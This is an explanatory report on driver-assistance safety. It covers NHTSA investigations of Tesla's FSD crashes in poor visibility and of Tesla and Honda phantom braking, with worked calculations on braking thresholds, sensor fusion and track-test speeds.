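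In both crashes there was time to brake. NHTSA concluded that the Williston trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car would have covered about 230 metres in that time, and full braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 68 metres. In Delray Beach, the car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, about 13 metres back from the truck's front bumper. At 11 mph, the truck took about 2.6 seconds to travel that distance, so its front crossed the Tesla's path when the Tesla was 80 metres away and needed 59 metres to stop. An AEB system that responded only once the truck was in the car's path would therefore have had about 0.7 seconds to confirm the obstacle, and one that predicted the truck's path would have had longer.

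### Why the side of a trailer did not count as an obstacle

Tesla's ACC used the camera and radar to determine whether a vehicle was ahead in the same lane. A truck crossing that lane is not a vehicle to follow, so AEB had to react to it. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed the agency's investigation of the Williston crash, which covered 43,781 cars, without finding a defect. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet's summary of the agency's reasoning, AEB of that period was meant to reduce rear-end collisions, not collisions with crossing traffic. Tesla's AEB was typical of the industry in this respect.

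A truck crossing at a right angle moves neither towards the radar nor away from it, so its echo shows the same closing speed as a sign or a bridge, and software that discounts such echoes will discount the truck too. The trailer's shape makes this worse. In Delray Beach, its lower edge was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road with open space beneath, so to a radar mounted low on the car it may have resembled an overhead sign more than the back of a vehicle. A neural network that processes camera images is reliable only for the kinds of view common in its training images, and AEB developers concentrated on the rear ends of vehicles.

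The Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened in opposite lighting, which suggests that the main cause was the design of the software, although poor contrast may have contributed at Williston. Tesla gave another explanation for Williston, saying that its system had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. But the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. The Delray Beach crash happened before dawn, and the trailer had amber marker lights and red-and-white reflective tape along its side.

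NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that Tesla's system "worked as designed" in the Williston crash, but that it was designed for limited tasks in a limited range of environments, according to BloombergNEF. Ford's ACC also worked as designed when it ignored stopped cars at high speed, but Tesla had a simple way to keep its cars away from crossing trailers. Limited-access highways have no cross traffic, and Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on those roads. Yet the software would have let the car travel at up to 90 mph on the highway at Williston. The five-mile stretch around the Delray Beach crash had 34 side roads and driveways. If the software had enforced the manual's restriction, neither car would have been under automatic steering, whether or not it could recognise a trailer.

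Tesla's changes after Williston focused on the driver. The Williston car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automatic driving. In September 2016, a software update shortened the time before the first alert and locked drivers out of automatic steering after three alerts. At more than 45 mph, the first alert came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three when following another vehicle. The Mountain View driver's car still had the three-minute limit in 2018. Such limits could not have helped in Delray Beach, where the driver's hands had gone undetected for only 7.7 seconds.

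In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more controls and alerts meant to keep drivers attentive. The electric-car news site Electrek reported that NHTSA later reopened the question of whether this was enough, because of crashes after the fix and the agency's own preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla has replaced its perception software since 2019, so the two trailer crashes are weak evidence about what its current cars can recognise.

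### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways, but despite the name it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. On November 28, 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona (Fortune, 2024).

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the one in Rimrock, that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The agency was interested in obstructions that a car cannot clear. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) explains that ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because cars have wipers and headlights.

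On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury, and was looking into six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the software did not detect impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes beyond the original four, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

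The upgrade also changed the alleged defect from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, in 2024, to a failure to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver, in 2026. Under the new allegation, cameras can have limits, as they must at Level 2, but the driver has to learn of them in time. This allegation is narrower but probably easier to prove, because NHTSA can compare the time of each alert with the time of each crash.

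Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock death to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate without the distance driven in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

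### What a degradation detector has to measure

When Tesla switched to cameras alone, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system to estimate how well the cameras can detect objects at a given moment. This is hard because the software cannot count the objects it misses. If glare hides a vehicle, the software detects nothing, just as it would on an empty road.

A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let p be the chance that there is a vehicle ahead within a certain distance and m the chance that the camera software misses such a vehicle. If false detections are rare, then the chance that a vehicle is there although the software has reported none is

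pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a vehicle is ahead before the camera's output is considered. If the camera detects nothing and its miss rate is 1 percent in clear weather, the chance that a vehicle is there is about 0.4 percent. If glare raises the miss rate to 50 percent, that chance is about 18 percent. Software that doesn't detect the glare continues to drive as if the risk were 0.4 percent. If it does detect the glare, it can slow down, or keep the last known position of a vehicle that disappeared from the image instead of deleting its track.

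Software can estimate indirectly how bad the view is by looking for overexposed areas, low contrast or a blocked lens, or by checking how far ahead it can still find lane lines. A vehicle that suddenly disappears when it had no way of leaving the lane is another clue. Tesla appears to use a trained classifier, since NHTSA has asked about the training images, thresholds and error counts of two of its systems, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

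Whatever the method, the result has to be compared with the car's speed. If the software can detect a stopped car no farther away than a distance D, then a car that reacts after a time t and brakes at a deceleration a can stop in time only if vt + v²/2a is at most D. The highest speed that allows this is

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at.

The table uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² and reaction times of 0.5 seconds for a car that brakes by itself and 2 seconds for a driver who reacts to the car's alert.

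| Distance at which the software detects a stopped car | Highest speed if the car brakes by itself | Highest speed if the driver brakes after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 41 mph | 25 mph |
| 50 m | 55 mph | 37 mph |
| 100 m | 81 mph | 61 mph |
| 150 m | 101 mph | 79 mph |

The same haze can therefore be harmless in town and dangerous on a highway. All these speeds would be lower on wet roads, where cars take longer to stop.

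The table assumes that the alert comes as soon as the obstacle is detectable, but NHTSA's findings are about alerts that came much later. At 65 mph, a car must start braking 1.8 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, so a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond needs an alert at least 3.8 seconds before impact. An alert 3 seconds before impact would cut the impact speed to about 44 mph, and one at 2.5 seconds would cut it only to 55 mph. With 2 seconds or less, the driver would hit the obstacle before starting to brake.

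To give the driver enough time, the software has to issue the alert when visibility is poor, without waiting to detect an obstacle. Most of these alerts will come when the road ahead is empty, so drivers will experience them as false alarms. Too many false alarms teach drivers to ignore the alert, which creates pressure to raise the threshold or soften the warning. The software could slow the car instead, which does not depend on the driver's reaction, but slowing for no visible reason annoys drivers and can surprise the traffic behind.

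### The July 2026 information request

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about these trade-offs in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. The most useful one for judging the defect covers the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system switching itself off. Tesla has to state how long the software takes to recognise the condition, how long it then takes to alert the driver, how much time passes between the alert and switch-off, and whether the car slows in the meantime. Adding the driver's response time and the braking time to these intervals would show whether a driver could have avoided each crash.

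Other requests concern the warning's strength and threshold. Tesla must explain why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It must also describe any changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how they affected missed detections. That answer should show whether Tesla made the software less cautious in fog because drivers complained about unnecessary braking.

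NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. The agency therefore also lists 15 examples of public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla CEO Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

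Tesla's answer was due on August 12, 2026. In early December the analysis still appeared to be open, and NHTSA had announced no recall. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths recorded in federal crash filings. Those filings are partly redacted, and nothing so far links the three crashes to poor visibility.

The outcome of the visibility investigation will matter beyond Level 2 systems. In 2025, NHTSA referred to the investigation when it questioned Tesla about its plans for a driverless system based on FSD. A car without a driver has nobody to alert, so it has to recognise poor visibility early enough to slow down or stop by itself.

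### One network from image to steering

Investigators of the Philadelphia crash could locate the failure because Ford's software kept a list of objects with confidence scores. An end-to-end network turns camera images into a path or driving commands without keeping such a list, and its designers train it as a whole, largely on recordings of human driving. Tesla switched FSD's city driving to this kind of network with version 12 in early 2024.

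If such a car fails to brake, there may be no entry recording "no vehicle". The network may have extracted nothing from the part of the image showing the vehicle, or it may have extracted the vehicle's position but given it too little weight in the driving output. Better images would help with the first failure but not the second.

Engineers can still test whether a vehicle influenced the driving commands by replaying the recorded images with the vehicle edited out. If the commands don't change, the vehicle had no influence on them. Engineers can also train a small extra network to read the positions of other vehicles from the main network's internal values, but this shows only what information is present, not whether the driving output depends on it. NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate the picture on the car's screen and the planned path, with the relevant road users. The picture has the same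 limitation, because a vehicle could appear on the screen without affecting the decision to keep going.

NHTSA found that FSD lost track of vehicles ahead, which suggests that Tesla could recover some record of other road users, at least for the software versions in those crashes. A manufacturer can keep outputs that track other road users alongside an end-to-end network, and an investigator would have good reason to ask for them.

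A single network also has advantages. A modular system discards information at each threshold. The Ford's last-moment detection of the Elantra, for instance, had no effect on the brakes because its confidence was too low. An end-to-end network can respond a little to weak evidence, and it can learn to slow down in fog from drivers who did so. But human eyes and cameras fail in different conditions. If low sun washes out the camera image while the recorded driver can still see the road, the driver has no reason to slow down, and the network may learn to keep its speed when its own input is poor, so a separate degradation detector would still be necessary.

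### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Musk argues that adding a poorer sensor to cameras can make the combined estimate worse. He wrote to the editor of Electrek that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Ordinary car radar separates objects poorly. When it disagrees with a good camera system, the camera is usually right, and trusting the radar can lead to false braking. Musk conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. The editor pointed him to existing models, but Musk did not reply on that point.

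In April 2025, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the image sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could help with glare, because processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. It cannot help as much with thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its updated degradation detection or in which cars.

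Radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, and sunlight does not blind radar. This is the physical basis for the critics' argument, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* repeats. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it, and glare affects it less than it affects a camera. But fog and dust scatter laser light too, so lidar helps less than radar in those conditions.

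Having a radar is not enough, however. Both Teslas that hit trailers had one, and so did the Ford in Philadelphia. What matters is how the software combines the sensors. Suppose that in glare the camera misses half of the vehicles ahead and the radar misses one in ten, independently of each other. If the car responds only when both sensors detect a vehicle, it misses

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55 percent,

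which is worse than the camera alone. If either sensor is enough, it misses 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent, but it also reacts to the false detections of both. A sensible compromise is to require agreement in clear conditions and trust the radar more when the camera is degraded. The software can do that only if it detects the degradation, so a car with radar needs this function as well.

Radar has the clearest advantage with moving vehicles, because software can easily separate them from signs and bridges. NHTSA's finding that FSD lost track of vehicles ahead therefore strongly favours radar if those vehicles were moving. If they had stopped, radar would have faced the same difficulty as in Philadelphia. The agency has not published their speeds.

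During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek expects it to contain Tesla's own proof that radar detects objects that cameras miss, but the document is not public, and the title could refer to something much narrower, such as a single test. NHTSA has also asked how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Measured distances would allow a direct comparison with radar.

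## Braking without cause: the Tesla and Honda investigations

Most of the crashes so far happened because a car failed to brake when it should have. False braking, popularly called phantom braking, is the opposite error, in which a car brakes with nothing in its way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened two investigations into false braking five days apart, one covering Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and the other Honda's CR-V and Accord. It closed the Tesla investigation in June 2026 without a recall. The Honda investigation has grown to about 3 million vehicles, and as of early December 2026 NHTSA had published neither a recall nor a closing document.

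### What the software mistakes for an obstacle

In a letter to Honda, NHTSA (2022) named bridges, railway crossings, steel plates and guard rails as objects that might trigger false braking because they reflect radar strongly. These objects are stationary, as is a broken-down car, so the software cannot tell them apart by speed. It has to rely on position, and small position errors are enough to make it mistake one for the other.

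From far away, an overpass is only a small angle above a car radar's axis. If its underside is 5 metres above the road and the radar is mounted at 0.5 metres, the angle is 4.3 degrees at 60 metres but only 1.7 degrees at 150 metres. Ordinary car radars measure height poorly or not at all. Even with a better one, a vertical mounting error of 1 degree shifts the estimated height by 2.6 metres at 150 metres. Slopes have a similar effect. On a 3 percent climb that levels off just ahead, the radar points straight at the underside of a bridge 150 metres away.

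The steel plates that road crews lay over trenches are harder to distinguish from cars. At 60 metres, a bumper half a metre above the road is less than half a degree higher than a plate lying on it. This is one reason the new US AEB standard uses a steel plate to test for false braking.

The software may correctly locate a guard rail or a vehicle in the next lane but misjudge the car's own path, especially at the start of a bend. Braking for real vehicles can also seem excessive to drivers. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of driver-assistance research, cites work in which ACC braked late or too hard when another vehicle cut in.

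Cameras produce different errors. Many drivers who complained about Teslas described sunny conditions and shadows on the road. NHTSA does not explain how a shadow could cause braking. A plausible mechanism is that a sharp-edged dark band across the lane resembles the dark area under a vehicle, and a single image may not show that the band is flat.

### What happens behind the car

The main danger in false braking is a rear-end collision, and it depends on how much speed the car loses, how quickly, and how the driver behind responds. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and the one in front loses speed Δv evenly over a time T, then holds its new speed. The driver behind starts braking after a time t, at a deceleration b. If t is at least as long as T, the gap between the cars shrinks by

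Δv(t − T/2) + Δv²/2b.

The first term is the distance lost before the following driver brakes, and the second is the distance lost while that driver slows to the new speed. The table gives the result for two cars at 70 mph, with the following driver braking at 6 m/s². If that driver starts braking before the front car has finished braking, the calculation still subtracts one car's motion from the other's.

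| Needless braking by the car in front | Deceleration | Gap lost if the driver behind brakes after 1.5 s | Gap lost if the driver behind brakes after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 10 mph in 3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2 m | 8 m |
| Loses 20 mph in 3 s | 3.0 m/s² | 7 m | 20 m |
| Loses 10 mph in 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 6 m | 13 m |
| Loses 20 mph in 1 s | 8.9 m/s² | 16 m | 29 m |
| Brakes hard for 2 s, losing 36 mph | 8 m/s² | 29 m | 53 m |
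| Brakes hard to a stop | 8 m/s² | 67 m | 114 m |

A following distance of one second at 70 mph is 31 metres, and two seconds is 63 metres. An attentive driver one second behind avoids a collision in every case except the full stop, though only barely after two seconds of hard braking. A driver who is looking away or following more closely can hit a car that braked for only a second or two. Heavy trucks need more room. When the driver behind takes 3 seconds to react, two seconds of hard braking by the car ahead shrinks the gap by 64 metres if the vehicle behind can brake at only 4 m/s², instead of 53.

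False braking can also do harm without a collision by leading drivers to switch off safety functions. Ayoub and colleagues cite a study by Reagan and McCartt in which drivers had turned off lane departure warning in 67 percent of the vehicles observed, partly because of false alarms. A driver who switches off AEB for the same reason loses its protection against real obstacles.

### Tesla: 25,900 reports and no recorded crash

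The Tesla investigation, PE22002, covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers had complained that their cars slowed suddenly with ACC, Autopilot or FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total without duplicates. It records no crashes, injuries or deaths.

The closing document treats AEB separately because Tesla's AEB brakes with audible and visible warnings, whether or not ACC is on. Two years earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) had described the alleged defect more broadly, including false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. The finding of a low hazard therefore applies to slowing under ACC and the functions built on it, and is little evidence about false AEB activations in Teslas.

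NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after braking in 148 recorded clips that an earlier analysis had identified as false slowdowns. NHTSA has not published those measurements. The figures in the closing document come from the complaints, which typically alleged a loss of 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds, or an average deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 m/s². The upper end would be close to an emergency stop, so ACC probably rarely braked that hard, or drivers misjudged it.

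NHTSA judged the hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes, did not come to a complete stop, and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. Drivers usually ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. The low rating is consistent with the table, where losing 20 mph in 3 seconds shortens the gap to an attentive driver behind by about 7 metres. Pressing the accelerator quickly makes that loss smaller.

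The absence of crashes is also fairly strong evidence. If 1 in 8,600 of the reported slowdowns had led to a crash, there would be about a 95 percent chance of at least one crash among 25,900 reports. This assumes that owners report crashes as readily as slowdowns and that the reports are independent. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicles but doesn't explain which reports they cover. If those vehicles account for all the reports, each had about seven on average, and a small group of owners supplied most of the evidence.

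Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but complaints continued. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the day it opened the investigation. If the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 more arrived between then and the end of 2023, though some may have concerned earlier incidents. The agency noticed that complaints rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, so publicity accounts for part of the increase and perhaps part of the decline.

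NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Dropping radar should have reduced false braking at overpasses, but the data suggests that camera errors offset that benefit, at least at first.

The agency wrote that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists, and it can reopen the matter.

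### Honda: reported crashes and an unfinished investigation

The Honda investigation concerns the company's AEB system, the Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS). According to CBT News, CMBS uses radar and cameras and warns the driver before braking hard. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24002, and extended it to CR-Vs from model years 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022.

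By then, NHTSA had received 1,294 owner complaints, 31 of which alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's own reports and removing duplicates brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore had no crash on record, which suggests that hard braking alone may have hurt some people in the cars. The public version of the agency's document does not include the total number of reports. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade outlet, reported 2,876 consumer complaints, but that number is more likely the total from all sources.

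Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts can be true, because a system can brake needlessly while working as designed.

A class action over the same system, on behalf of more than 100,000 drivers, went to trial in California in March 2026, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. Honda argued that the system was imperfect but not defective, and that the owner's manuals described its limitations. The jury rejected the contract claims and could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reported this partial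 win as a win for Honda. NHTSA has to decide a different question, whether the braking poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

On July 24, 2026, Honda announced a free software update for 2018–2020 Accords and most 2017–2019 CR-Vs. Honda's *Product Update* (2026) initially attributed "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to software programming issues. A week later, Honda replaced that explanation with wording about enhancing the "driver experience". According to the new version, the update changes when and how strongly the car decelerates, and covers ACC and road departure mitigation as well as CMBS. In *Product Update*, a message to dealers, Blank (2026) wrote that Honda planned to notify owners from late August.

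The change of wording does not prove a safety defect, but the first version is Honda's clearest public acknowledgement that software could cause the problem. NHTSA added 2020–2022 CR-Vs and Accords in 2024, but of these the update covers only the 2020 Accord. It also leaves out the Insight and Passport, which are in a separate engineering analysis of an estimated 295,125 vehicles. For those models, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash.

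### Why the two cases differ

The number of reports would suggest that Tesla had the bigger problem.

| | Tesla, PE22002 | Honda, EA24002 |
|---|---|---|
| Function that braked | ACC, Autopilot or FSD | AEB |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 3 million |
| Reports | 25,900 | Probably 2,876 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1 |
| Reported crashes | 0 | 47 |
| Reported injury incidents | 0 | 93 |
| Software update | February and March 2022 | From July 2026, for some of the cars |
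| Status in early December 2026 | Closed without a recall | No recall or closing document |

Tesla had nearly 40 times as many reports per vehicle as Honda, but no reported crashes. The most likely reason is that AEB brakes much harder than ACC. AEB also stays active when the driver is in control, including in dense city traffic with short gaps, whereas many Tesla complaints came from higher-speed roads.

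Overriding the brakes may also be harder in a Honda. Tesla drivers typically did so by pressing the accelerator, but a Honda driver's foot may already be on the accelerator when AEB acts. NHTSA therefore asked in *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) whether the driver must release the pedal completely and press it again to cancel the braking.

The agency also asked Honda for the speed before and after each stored braking event, its duration and maximum deceleration, and the stage of braking the system had reached. Honda marked its incident data confidential, so outsiders cannot tabulate those events as in the table above. They can only infer from the type of function and the reported crashes that Honda's braking was more severe.

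Some of the 47 crashes reported in the Honda case may have been ordinary rear-end collisions. Three million cars driven for several years will be in many of these, and an owner whose car was hit after braking may wrongly blame the system. The reports are too few to rule this out without the recorded data. They are enough to justify requesting that data, though, which NHTSA could not say of any crash in the Tesla case.

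### What complaints can show

Complaints are useful for detecting a problem and identifying the conditions in which it occurs. NHTSA noticed the Tesla problem through a rise in complaints, and drivers' accounts of sunlight and shadows suggest that the camera was the source. Comparing complaint dates with software versions can also show whether an update probably helped.

Complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because they do not record miles driven or similar events that went unreported. Their number also depends on how easy it is to complain and how much publicity the problem gets. NHTSA's count of Honda complaints rose from 278 in June 2022 to 1,397 in July 2024, but the agency widened the range of model years between those dates, so the two figures do not cover the same group of cars.

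Searching a complaint database adds another source of error. Ayoub and colleagues searched 440,999 complaints that NHTSA received between October 2015 and May 2021 for terms such as "automatic braking" and "adaptive cruise control", and found 1,141 about driver assistance problems, or about 0.26 percent. A complaint would not have matched the listed terms if the driver wrote only that the car "slammed on its brakes for no reason". A complaint about several faulty components also appears in the database more than once.

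Drivers' accounts are incomplete because drivers cannot know what the software detected. A driver who reports an empty road may have missed a vehicle cutting in, or may not have realised that a bridge could trigger braking. Owners also notice every false braking event, but they usually notice a missed detection only if it leads to a near miss or a crash. A manufacturer trying only to reduce complaints would therefore tend to make its system brake less often, even where that increased the risk of missing a real obstacle.

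### How certain the software must be before it brakes

This conflict has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and C_false the cost of braking for a false one. The expected cost of not braking is p × C_miss, and the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false. If correct decisions cost nothing, the software should brake when

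p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a real obstacle is 9 times as bad as braking for a false one, AEB should brake when the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 10 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. On this reasoning, AEB should brake on quite weak evidence, since hitting a stopped car is far worse than a moment of needless braking.

Manufacturers set higher thresholds partly because the driver may brake anyway, which lowers C_miss, the expected harm if the car does not brake by itself. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop but the driver would prevent it in 99 percent of cases. A miss is then, on average, only 10 times as bad as a false stop, and the threshold rises to about 9 percent. If a distracted driver would prevent only half of the collisions, the threshold drops to 0.2 percent. A car that monitors its driver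 could therefore reasonably brake on weaker evidence when the driver is looking away.

The risks of waiting and of braking falsely also change from moment to moment. Waiting adds little risk while the obstacle is far away, because the car can still stop later, with better evidence, but it becomes dangerous as the last moment for braking approaches. A false stop is almost harmless on an empty road and far more dangerous with a truck close behind, so a rear-facing sensor could help to set the threshold. Braking in stages, as Honda's system does, can also limit the harm from a mistake, because mild early braking gives the software time to check.

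### Why manufacturers want two sensors to agree

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real obstacles are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular car. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 stationary objects that the radar registers is a real obstacle in the car's path. The software recognises 99 percent of real obstacles and wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 objects, it will then raise

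- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 correct alarms, and
- 9,999 × 0.001 = about 10 false ones.

About 9 percent of the alarms are real (0.99 / (0.99 + 10)). A car that registered 1,000 such objects an hour would brake for nothing about once an hour.

Now suppose the car brakes only if a camera confirms the radar's alarm. The camera recognises 95 percent of real obstacles and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms. Correct alarms fall from 0.99 to 0.94, and false ones from 10 to 0.1. About 90 percent of the remaining alarms are real, but the system misses 6 percent of real obstacles instead of 1 percent. Ford made a similar choice when it required high confidence from radar and camera combined. To reach 90 percent without a second sensor, the software would have to reduce its false alarms from 1 in 1,000 objects to about 1 in 90,000.

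The improvement depends on the sensors making different mistakes. A bridge in sunlight can return a radar echo and cast a shadow across the lane at about the same distance, so it may cause false alarms in both the radar and the camera. If the camera confirmed 20 percent of the radar's false alarms instead of 1 percent, only about 32 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. Repeated measurements by the same sensor remove random noise, but a steel plate keeps returning an echo until the car has driven over it.

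## Automatic emergency braking on the test track and in the US safety standard

Manufacturers rarely publish the thresholds at which their cars brake, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how a given car balances the risk of missing an obstacle against the risk of braking needlessly. Track tests partly fill this gap, because engineers know exactly what is ahead of the car and can repeat an approach with one thing changed, such as the speed, the light or a pedestrian's clothes.

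### Stopped cars at higher speeds

In a stopped-vehicle test, the driver approaches a soft replica of a car at a set speed and leaves the braking to AEB. Instruments record when the warning comes, when the brakes act and how fast the test car is moving if it hits the replica. The set speed largely determines how hard the test is.

According to the NTSB, the main test programmes ran their tests far below highway speed when Ford built the two Mach-Es that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The table compares those tests with the current IIHS test and the San Antonio crash, assuming braking at 8 m/s².

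| Test | Fastest approach to a stopped car with AEB | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), NHTSA's ratings, 2022 models | 25 mph | 8 m |
| IIHS, until 2022 | 25 mph | 8 m |
| Euro NCAP, 2022 models | 50 mph (80 km/h) | 31 m |
| IIHS, since 2024 | 43 mph | 23 m |
| San Antonio crash, for comparison | 74.7 mph | 70 m |

The Mach-E did well in the older tests, but stopping from 25 mph is not evidence that it can stop from 75 mph, which takes nine times the distance.

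IIHS dropped its old test because by the end of 2022 every car earned the top rating. The replacement, described in IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and uses a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. The car and the motorcycle stand either in the middle of the lane or off to one side. Their position matters because FCW and AEB respond inconsistently to stationary vehicles at the side of the road, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets*. With the semitrailer, IIHS scores only the warning, and the test driver steers out of the lane.

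Speed reduction counts for two thirds of the score and the warning for one third. A warning earns points if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, full braking has to begin 1.2 seconds before impact to avoid the crash, so a driver warned at 2.1 seconds has 0.9 seconds to respond. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds would still hit the car at about 30 mph. Even a warning that earns points is therefore a weak substitute for automatic braking.

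Manufacturers improved quickly after IIHS tightened its requirements. In April 2024, 3 of the first 10 small SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating, and by February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did. The share was above 70 percent for model year 2025 and above 77 percent for the 2026 models tested by March, according to IIHS (2026). Some of the gain came from redesigns of individual models. The 2025 Mazda CX-5 earned a poor rating and the redesigned 2026 version earned a good one, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*.

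Cars failed most often in tests with the motorcycle. Those with a good rating stopped short of the replica car in every run, but a few hit the motorcycle. Every car with an acceptable rating hit it in the 43 mph test, some with an impact speed above 25 mph, and those with a poor rating hit it even in the 31 mph test.

A plausible reason is that a motorcycle is less than half as wide as a car, so a camera has to be less than half as far away for it to fill the same width of the image. Suppose the software can recognise a stopped car at 60 metres and a stopped motorcycle at 25. An approaching car needs 23 metres to stop from 43 mph, which leaves about 0.1 seconds to confirm the motorcycle before braking. From 31 mph it needs 12 metres, which leaves almost a second.

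None of these tests covers a cut-out like the one the Ford in Philadelphia may have faced, because Euro NCAP's cut-out tests reveal only moving vehicles. At the top test speed of 56 mph, a car would have to start braking fully 1.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle. If that vehicle came into view 2 seconds before impact, the software would have 0.4 seconds to detect it and decide to brake.

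### Pedestrians at night

Pedestrian AEB has its own tests, in which a dummy crosses the car's path, stands in it or walks along it. At first, IIHS rated only daytime performance. It added a night test after its own crash study found no benefit on dark roads, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*. The dummies in the IIHS rating test always wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

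In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night to test how clothing affects braking. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints in a pattern like that on roadworkers' clothing. Light towers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US federal recommendation is 20 lux. The cars used low beams in every condition, and also made runs with high beams towards the dummy in black on the unlit road.

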